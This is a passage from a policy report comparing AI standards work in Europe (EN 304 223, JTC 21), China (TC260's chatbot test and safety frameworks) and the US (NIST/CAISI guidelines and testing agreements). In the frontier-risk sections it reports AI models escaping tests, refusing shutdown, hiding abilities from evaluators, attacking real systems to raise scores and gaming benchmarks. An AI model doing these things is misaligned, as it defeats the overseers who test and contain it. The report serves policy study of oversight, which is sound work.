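Each principle mixes requirements and recommendations, but a company that ignores all of them breaks no law. Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, it is not a harmonised one, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. Following it therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act. This helps explain why the standard was finished quickly, since companies have little reason to fight over a text with no legal consequences, and most of this one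 restates what security engineers already recommended for other software.

Britain had already used this route for the security of consumer devices such as baby monitors and smart speakers. In 2018 the government published a code for them, also with thirteen points, which ETSI turned into a specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020. Parliament then passed a law on connected products, and since April 2024 manufacturers have had to follow rules drawn from three of the points. They may not ship devices with a universal default password, they must give people a way to report security flaws, and they must state how long they will provide updates.

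Those were among the easiest points to check, since an inspector can look for a default password in minutes. The AI code has fewer provisions of that kind. A government that wanted to make part of it compulsory would probably start with the provisions that call for records and a way to report flaws, but compliance with these would show little about whether a model is hard to steal.

### Gaps at the frontier

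EN 304 223 sets a baseline for every kind of AI system, from a shop's chatbot to a frontier model. It requires developers to protect their models and consider who might attack them, but it does not specify how strong an attacker their defences must withstand. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, and keep trying for years. A developer could satisfy all thirteen of the standard's principles with defences that would stop ordinary criminals but not such a service. The EU's general-purpose AI code has a similar gap.

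The British code is also about protecting AI systems from attack. Its testing principle covers whether outsiders can break or manipulate the system, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. One provision is relevant to the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests. Under it, developers must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job. That is sound advice, but those models went beyond the access their developers had meant to give them, and a rule about permissions works only if the system cannot get round them.

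JTC 21's standards bear on frontier models even less directly, because they apply to a system's intended use rather than the underlying model's abilities. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It also argues that the Act's measures of performance, including accuracy and robustness, suit agents poorly because agents can act over long periods and adapt. Accuracy and robustness are two of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards. The committee may develop sound ways to measure them in software that sorts job applications, yet give companies little guidance on measuring them in an agent that runs a recruitment department.

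### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in the EU, counted JTC 21's members in January 2025 and found that just over half came from companies or consultancies and about a tenth from civil society groups. The count does not show who wrote which clause, and companies do employ most of the people who build AI systems. But a small charity would have to commit a large part of its staff to three years of meetings.

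Public money closes some of the gap. StandICT.eu, an EU programme, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, according to the European Commission. That averages under €8,000 each, which might cover travel and a few weeks of work. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists Christian Grafenauer, the convenor of the work on the finished standard EN 18286, among the programme's fellows. EU law also lets bodies representing consumers, workers and small firms join the committees, although they cannot vote. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

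Companies can join ETSI directly, including those based outside Europe. After complaints that this gave large foreign firms too much influence, the EU changed its law in 2022 so that only national standards bodies can make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The rule does not apply to texts like the British code, which came to ETSI without such a request.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the committees reach their decisions. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the mix of experts in JTC 21. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards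 more transparent. By then JTC 21 had finished its first standard and written most of the others.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies usually sell their texts. DIN (2026) charges from €149.80 for a bilingual edition of the EN 18286 draft. A manufacturer can easily afford this, but it is harder for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what procedures the recruiter's software supplier claims to follow, especially since a complete set would include many documents.

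In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request by two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, to see four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose the four. By that reasoning, the public gained a strong claim to read EN 18286 once the Commission had cited it.

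The judgment concerned only access to documents that the Commission held. It did not abolish copyright in standards or require anyone to put them all online. It also does little to help readers during the enquiry, when they could still influence the text, because a draft is not yet part of EU law. The Greek standards body put the consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), on its website, while the German one sold it. ETSI lets anyone download its standards for free, so the optional British text is easier to obtain than the European one with legal force.

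The standards bodies reasonably reply that selling standards helps to pay for the committees. If that income disappeared, companies or governments would have to replace it, and relying more on companies would worsen the imbalance that critics already complain about. Public funding would avoid that problem, at least for the few standards that support a law.

### Rights and technical committees

A committee that writes standards for lifts decides how strong a cable should be, whereas JTC 21's standards cover systems that affect whether people get jobs, loans or asylum. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. If JTC 21 set a permitted gap, an unelected committee would be making discrimination policy. If it only told companies to measure the gap and judge whether it was acceptable, the company selling the tool would decide,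 and would still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

Defenders of the committees argue that elected lawmakers decided in the Act that high-risk systems need good data, human oversight and protection for fundamental rights, and that the committees only work out how companies can meet those requirements. The Commission checks the result before citing it, and an authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC add that JTC 21 has drawn "the widest participation of stakeholders ever engaged in European AI standardization" and has a task group devoted to including people who would otherwise be absent. Without standards, each company would have to interpret the Act with its own lawyers, which would be hardest for small firms.

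Most of this reply holds for EN 18286, which covers procedures and leaves the hard judgements to be made elsewhere. It is weaker for the standards on risk management and data, where the committee must either say something about how much harm is tolerable or explicitly leave that to companies. The Commission's check does not fully answer the objection, because its officials compare a standard with a law that does not settle these questions. Lawmakers could settle the most sensitive ones themselves or have the Commission write specifications that elected governments review. The committee would then only have to work out how to measure the result.

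## China's AI standards committee

A deputy head of China's internet regulator chairs TC260, the committee that writes the country's AI safety standards. In Europe, European Commission officials only observe while standards bodies draft. TC260 has written a test for chatbots that companies cannot easily avoid, because they have to report the results when they register a service. It has also published three frameworks that discuss the gravest risks of AI, but companies have no duty to follow them.

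### Who runs TC260

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which issues national standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to a March 2026 meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* describes a first meeting in January 2016 at which a CAC vice minister presided and the head of the CAC spoke.

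Companies, universities and state research institutes do much of the drafting. In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI security, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens.

### Three kinds of text

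The committee can publish a technical document under its own name, with a number such as TC260-003. This is the quickest route because no other agency has to issue the text.

The Standardization Administration and the market regulator issue recommended national standards, which carry the code GB/T. These have a higher status than technical documents, but companies can still choose whether to follow them. Companies must comply with mandatory national standards, which carry the code GB.

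TC260 also publishes frameworks and practice guides, sometimes after short consultations. In summer 2026, people had two weeks to comment on a draft guide to secure interaction by AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*.

### A test for chatbots

In 2023 the Chinese government issued interim measures on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. A company offering a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people had to assess the service's safety and register it with the authorities, a procedure known as filing. The measures did not set out a method for the assessment.

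TC260 released a draft method in October 2023. The final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), is dated 29 February 2024. The committee officially unveiled it on 4 March, according to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*. Companies that file a service should carry out the assessment in the document's ninth chapter and submit the report. Officials can also use the document as a reference when they judge a service.

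The assessment covers 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean safety or security, and here it includes political control of content.

The company writes its own bank of test questions and its own list of keywords. TC260-003 recommends at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The company then takes random samples:

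| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96 per cent free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, with keywords and classification software | 10 per cent of all the data | 98 per cent free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers, checked separately by people, keywords and classification software | 1,000 questions for each method | 90 per cent free of the 31 risks |
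| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The questions the model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

A company must also reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category in Chinese internet rules. It must obtain consent before training on personal information. If it builds its service on another company's model, that model must already be on file with the regulator. It must assess whether its supply of chips and software is secure.

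A company can assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report, much as American telephone companies needed an officer's signature for their 911 certifications. The company can report that its service fails a requirement if it explains why. If it has used a different measure that works equally well, it must supply evidence.

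The sampling rules suit content that officials want to keep rare, but they would work badly for dangerous abilities. Suppose a question bank has 2,000 questions and 20 of them cover one of the less heavily tested risks, the lowest numbers that TC260-003 recommends. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about ten of them, and a model that answered all ten badly could still score 99 per cent. That may be tolerable for poor business ethics, but a single accurate answer about making a nerve agent could help an attacker. In any case, help with weapons is not one of the 31 risks.

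### The test becomes a national standard

TC260 produced a draft national standard based on the document in May 2024. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The government issued it on 25 April 2025, the committee posted it on its website on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 November, 20 months after the date of the technical document. In the meantime, companies filing services could work from TC260-003.

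The national standard is looser in some ways. Most of the sampling numbers are now in an appendix marked "for reference", although the main text keeps the 90 per cent pass mark for answers and the 5 per cent limit for data sources. The main text no longer requires companies to submit an assessment report when they file, but according to the introduction, the standard supports "filing and registration management", as well as testing and evaluation. The standard also drops the requirements to build only on registered models and to assess the supply of chips. But it adds rules for models that run on a user's own device, and companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

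The standard also leaves out TC260-003's only passage on frontier risks. That passage told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this, so the omission removed only a general warning.

### Frontier risks

The committee has dealt with these risks mainly in its AI safety governance frameworks, which it has published every September since 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version already mentioned that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

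The second version, released on 15 September 2025, went further. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to its warning that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its remedies included keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data and building "circuit breakers" that people could use in an extreme situation. Its advice on open models, which anybody can download and modify, only called for stronger assessment of how their flaws spread to other systems, although Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models.

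The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last example matches what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July. A Chinese model posed a similar problem in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

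None of these frameworks is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the second to NIST's voluntary AI risk framework, and the third, according to its preface, aims to build consensus on good practice. However, they can lead to firmer texts. Four months after the first framework, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

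In 2026 the work turned to agents:

| Date | Text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| May | Guidelines on agents from the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry | Duties for developers, stated in general terms |
| 27 June | Plan for a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications | None until the finished standard takes effect |
| 1 July | TC260 guidelines on deploying and using agents | Guidance |
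| 29 July | TC260 draft guide on secure interaction between agents | Draft for comment |
| 14 September | Third safety governance framework | Guidance |

The May guidelines tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* describes the July guidelines as advice for organisations that deploy agents. A company could reasonably claim to have improved its controls without showing that they work, so the guidelines need some kind of test for those controls.

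China plans a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) orders work on 29 mandatory standards and lists this one first. It puts TC260 in charge of drafting the agent standard and allows 18 months, the longest period on the list, so the text is due around the end of 2027. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, thinks the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

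It may still miss the most serious cases. Its title refers to agent applications, but the escapes that alarmed officials in 2026 happened in laboratories, before or outside any public service. The existing filing rules have the same gap because they cover services offered to the public, so a company that uses a powerful model only in its own research would not have to put it through the chatbot test.

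### Why a voluntary text binds

TC260-003 was never a mandatory standard, but a company had to file its chatbot with the regulator before launching it in China, and the document described what to put in the report. A company that ignored it gave the regulator a reason to refuse or delay the service. American defence contractors were in a similar position when a contract clause required them to follow a NIST guideline, but they could give up government work and keep their other customers, whereas a Chinese company that cannot file its chatbot loses the public market at home.

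The same committee wrote the frameworks under the same regulator, and many of the same institutions contributed, but a company can ignore their advice on circuit breakers without any penalty in the filing process. This is fairly strong evidence that enforcement through filing matters more than who writes the text. It also means that the regulator decides, according to its priorities, which advice becomes a real duty. Sheehan and Singer argue that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and the 31 risks fit that description.

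The filing does not make every number in the document a strict rule. A report can conclude that a service meets the requirements only "partially", and TC260-003 does not state what happens then. An official could reject the service, ask for changes or accept the company's explanation. The company also writes the questions, so a weak question bank would make the pass mark easy to reach. CSET, in the introduction to its translation of the national standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

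### How much companies shape the text

Companies made up 17 of the 35 organisations that drafted TC260-003, and 23 of the 41 that drafted the national standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Companies make up a similar share of the European AI committee's members. But both Chinese lists begin with two state bodies (an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre), and neither includes a consumer group, a campaign group or a foreign company. Foreign companies in the new AI working group may have more influence on later texts.

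Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two institutions tied to the CAC among the third framework's drafters, but refers to the companies only as a group. The notice on the mandatory agent standard lists the same two state bodies and the state-owned operator China Mobile. It does not list the companies that build the best-known Chinese models, although they could join later.

Outside experts matter too, and they form a fairly small circle. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, helped to draft TC260-003 and later wrote a public explanation of the second framework that singled out its treatment of extreme risks. Several drafters of the national standard, including Bao Chenfu of Baidu and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, also contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026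 report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. The report assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on evaluation and verification than on setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. So people who help write China's standards have publicly backed work that identifies weaknesses in current AI safety rules, including the shortage of tests that outsiders can check.

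The lists of drafters do not show who proposed a clause, who objected to it or what the regulator insisted on. For example, the public record does not explain why the warning about deceptive and self-copying AI disappeared between 2024 and 2025. The drafters may have thought the frameworks covered it better, companies may have objected, or the warning may have been too vague for a national standard.

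TC260-003 requires companies to disclose some facts about a service, such as its intended uses and limitations, but they have no duty to publish the assessment reports they submit to the regulator. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many services failed at first, how often officials ran their own tests, or whether the pass marks changed how companies trained their models. The FCC could compare telephone companies' claims with its outage reports, and it published its evidence and two commissioners' dissents when it made the 911 practices compulsory. The CAC may have comparable evidence about chatbots, but other governments considering a similar filing system cannot examine it.

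## The American AI standards centre and its consortium

Unlike China, the United States does not require companies to report test results before they launch a public chatbot. NIST, which writes the country's AI guidelines, has no power to impose such a requirement. It depends on outsiders to help write the guidelines and on AI companies to let it test their models.

A small centre inside NIST does most of this work. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre kept roughly the same job of writing guidance, helping industry with voluntary standards and evaluating models. In autumn 2026, after President Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" in place of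 "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Joining the consortium

NIST announced a consortium to support the centre in November 2023 and launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations. Early members included Cisco and Meta. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was missing from the member list. By March 2026 the consortium had more than 290 members, according to NIST (2026).

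NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* set out the terms of membership. An organisation writes to NIST offering expertise, products, data or models. NIST screens it and then signs a cooperative research and development agreement with it, the usual contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Federal laboratories cannot pay their partners under these contracts, so members cover their own staff costs. Foreign organisations may join, but individuals may not, and the agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally. NIST accepts suitable applicants first come, first served, so the balance between companies and campaign groups depends on which of them apply and have staff to spare.

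Under a 2026 amendment to the agreement, members must also keep their own public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph. They can repost NIST's announcements but must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The approved paragraph states that NIST does not endorse any product, so the rule is probably meant mainly to stop companies from advertising their membership, but it would equally restrain a member who thought the work was going wrong. By contrast, the telephone council adopts its recommendations at public meetings.

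In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, added innovation and the adoption of AI to its aims, and announced six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Early drafts of standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation | Tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI |
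| Evaluation methods | Finding the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| BENGAL | Work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on false, leaked or easily manipulated output from language models |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing data, models and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Sharing ways to measure what AI can do in these fields |

NIST restarted the chemical and biological group from the old consortium. It later planned another, Task Group 8, on what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them.

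A task group's work can be published in two ways. NIST can use it in a guideline issued under NIST's own name, usually after public comment on a draft. Or the group can prepare a "zero draft", a standard written as fully as possible, which a private standards organisation then finishes under its own procedure. A committee that starts with a full text should finish sooner than one that, like Europe's AI committee, starts without one. By March 2026 NIST had released only outlines of two zero drafts.

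### The misuse guideline

NIST AI 800-1 is CAISI's guideline on the risk that people will deliberately use a powerful model to cause harm, for example by building a weapon or attacking computer networks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked for such guidance. NIST published the first draft on 26 July 2024 and gave the public until 9 September to comment, according to Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). Also on 26 July, NIST finalized three other AI documents that it had issued as drafts earlier that year, so the procedure can be quick.

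The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), gives developers seven objectives: identify how people might misuse a model, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this. The draft lists example practices under each objective, but each organisation decides what is appropriate and proportionate.

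More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to acknowledge how poorly anyone could measure misuse risk and to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. A footnote in the second draft partly does this, stating that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, belonged to the consortium and also commented publicly. Schuett, who co-wrote *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800 1*, was also a member of a consortium working group. Members could therefore influence the text through both the consortium and public comments.

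NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists five main changes. NIST added an appendix on measuring misuse risk, and two long ones applying the guideline to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. It put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. It also explained how developers of open models could use the guideline in proportion to their risks, and added advice for other businesses that handle models, such as cloud providers and app stores.

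Groups with quite different aims were pleased with the second draft. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy campaigned for stricter laws, but its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier advice. Both groups could find their advice in the draft because NIST mostly added material. Neither had reason to object to an added appendix, but a numerical threshold for when a developer must hold back a model would have displeased one of them.

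The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind it. The comment period closed in March. In its annual report for the 2025 fiscal year, NIST still called the text "Draft AI 800-1", and the draft was not among the evaluation guidelines NIST presented to an advisory committee in March 2026. NIST did draw on it when it began adapting its general computer security controls to AI systems.

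CAISI's next testing guideline, NIST AI 800-2, was narrower. It deals with automated benchmarks, in which a computer gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The first draft, published in January 2026, covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the outcome. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gave people 60 days to comment by email and said that CAISI did not plan to publish the comments. For the misuse guideline, people could comment through a public government website. If CAISI does not publish the comments on the new draft, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whose advice it took.

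Researchers at Princeton University argued in the consultation that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate aim, because a model can score well on average and still fail unpredictably.

### Why tests are hard to standardise

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, covers how to run automated benchmarks. It leaves out how to interpret the results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and most issues specific to testing agents. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release would need guidance on all three.

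Tests saturate when the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, and they can then no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. Suppose a safety policy calls for extra safeguards when a model scores above 50 per cent on a set of biology questions. If every new model scores 95 per cent, the policy treats them all alike, and developers will say, perhaps rightly, that the questions were too easy to prove any danger. The misuse guideline warns that an inexpensive early test can suggest a dangerous ability that disappears under more realistic conditions. Evaluators therefore write a harder test, and any standard that named the old one is out of date.

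Test questions also leak into training data, so a model can score well without having the ability being tested. In the summer of 2026, NIST started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

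An AI system also changes after it is tested, unlike a telephone company's backup generator. Its developer may update the model, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards, and other companies adapt it for their own products. A test score therefore applies only to the version and set-up that were tested.

Agents pose a further problem because the final result may not show what happened on the way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake in one of the steps. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave, even in such simple cases. Agents may also cheat on standard tests, and CAISI has published research on how they try to raise their scores.

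Misuse is even harder to test. An attack usually takes several steps, and a model may help with only a few of them. An evaluator cannot ethically build a weapon to find out whether the model's instructions work, and the few people who know enough to judge those instructions often cannot share what they know.

### What a score of 20 out of 100 means

Even a sound test gives only an estimate. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that can complete at least 25 per cent of a certain kind of hacking task. Evaluators write 100 such tasks, and the model completes 20.

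The 100 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the evaluators could have written, and with another 100 the model might have completed 17 or 24. Statisticians measure this luck of the draw with the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of tasks completed and *n* is the number of tasks. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors each way, so here it is roughly 12 to 28 per cent. The Wilson interval, a slightly better formula for small samples, gives 13 to 29 per cent.

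The 25 per cent limit lies inside that range, so the test does not show whether the model's true success rate is above or below it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 25 per cent would complete 20 or fewer of 100 tasks about one time in seven.

If the evaluators write 1,000 tasks and the model completes 200, the score is still 20 per cent, but the range narrows to about 18 to 23 per cent, so the model is very probably below the limit. The range shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks make it about three times narrower. Bringing the top of the range just under 25 per cent would take about 300 tasks for a score of 20 per cent and about 1,800 for a score of 23 per cent.

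A standard therefore has to state whether uncertainty in a score counts for or against the developer. If a model passes whenever its score is below 25 per cent, the model in the example passes on 100 tasks. If the whole uncertainty range has to be below 25 per cent, it fails, and the developer has a reason to run a bigger test. If a rule required action only when the whole range was above the limit, a developer could avoid acting by testing on very few tasks. China's chatbot standard has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A chatbot that refuses 285 of 300 forbidden questions scores exactly the required 95 per cent, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 92 to 97 per cent.

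Adding tasks to a test reduces only the error due to chance. If 1,000 tasks are variations on 50 ideas, they carry much less information than the formula assumes, and if they do not resemble what a real attacker does, adding more will not help. NIST AI 800-3 proposed a more careful method, a generalised linear mixed model, which allows for some questions being harder than others. NIST tried it on the scores of 22 frontier models in three common tests and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely. But the method still needs well-chosen questions, and in biology or weapons design only a few specialists can write them.

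### Ten practices for incidents

CAISI had more success with a text about procedure, which did not need an agreed way to measure a model. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, issued ten practices for incidents during model training or evaluation. Broadly, they advise developers on how to prepare for, detect, stop, recover from and report cases in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines the limits set for it.

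The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NIST to include AI in existing guidance on incident response. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society. Participants warned that an agent may do damage faster than people can react. They also noted that investigators need records of what a model wrote and did, but that these records can contain sensitive information.

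According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's report on the workshop set out plans to revise the agency's main guide to computer incidents, write separate voluntary principles for highly capable agents in training and evaluation, and convene Task Group 8 from organisations that build or test such agents. The report set no deadlines.

CAISI wrote the text on training and evaluation with the NSA's AI security centre and CISA. They produced it quickly, probably because the summer's escapes had made it urgent. ExecutiveGov reports that it draws on NIST's incident guide and on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. Members of Task Group 8 gave feedback, but ExecutiveGov does not mention a public comment period, so organisations outside the group may have had no say. Limiting feedback to the group would have saved time, and its members know most about the problem,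 but some of them are also likely to be the developers whose conduct the practices describe.

The practices are voluntary. No regulator checks whether a developer follows them, and ignoring them breaks no federal rule. They could become binding if a federal agency put them in a contract, or if a developer named them in the safety framework that California requires.

### Testing agreements

CAISI learns about unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and is helping the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal buyers.

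Under the agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after release and tell the developer in confidence what it found. Developers waive the terms of service that normally forbid attacks on the model's safeguards. They often supply a version with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the model can do, including what it would normally refuse. Specialists from other agencies take part through a taskforce that CAISI convenes, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Some tests can take place in classified facilities. Separate agreements with research groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio give CAISI access to non-public tests.

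By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST says the benchmark guideline reflects this experience. The figure does not show how many evaluations found serious problems, or whether any developer delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard as a result. NIST describes the improvements that follow as voluntary. CAISI's findings on American models go to the developers and to other agencies.

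### Early access under the June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies a larger role than CAISI in early access to AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring a model's hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These partners use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new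 models.

The Commerce Department is only one of those consulted, through the director of NIST. This role was a late addition, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the order with a draft from May. The draft also allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from people familiar with the meeting and from other reports. The framework reportedly covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. Developers were to submit models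 nearly ready for launch, which would reduce the problem of a model changing after its test. During the review the model would be kept in a secure environment, and even the developer's staff might have limited access to it. If so, the framework would cover a company's use of its own unreleased model, which most AI rules do not.

Models that anybody can download were apparently excluded from government review. Their developers would face fewer hurdles, but some feared that customers would come to prefer reviewed models. The exclusion would also apply to the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

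Supporters of both stricter and lighter regulation criticised the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question its decisions.

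The government has a good reason to keep the test itself secret, because published hacking tasks would soon end up in training data and might help attackers. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners, and a company that does not know the definition cannot tell whether the framework covers it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), a contributor pointed out that there were no established criteria for trusted partners and proposed that NIST write and publish some. NIST would suit that job better than the NSA because publishing guidance is a core part of its work.

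### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, which is modest by the standards of AI companies, that budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The chairs of the European code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, the Associated Press reports.

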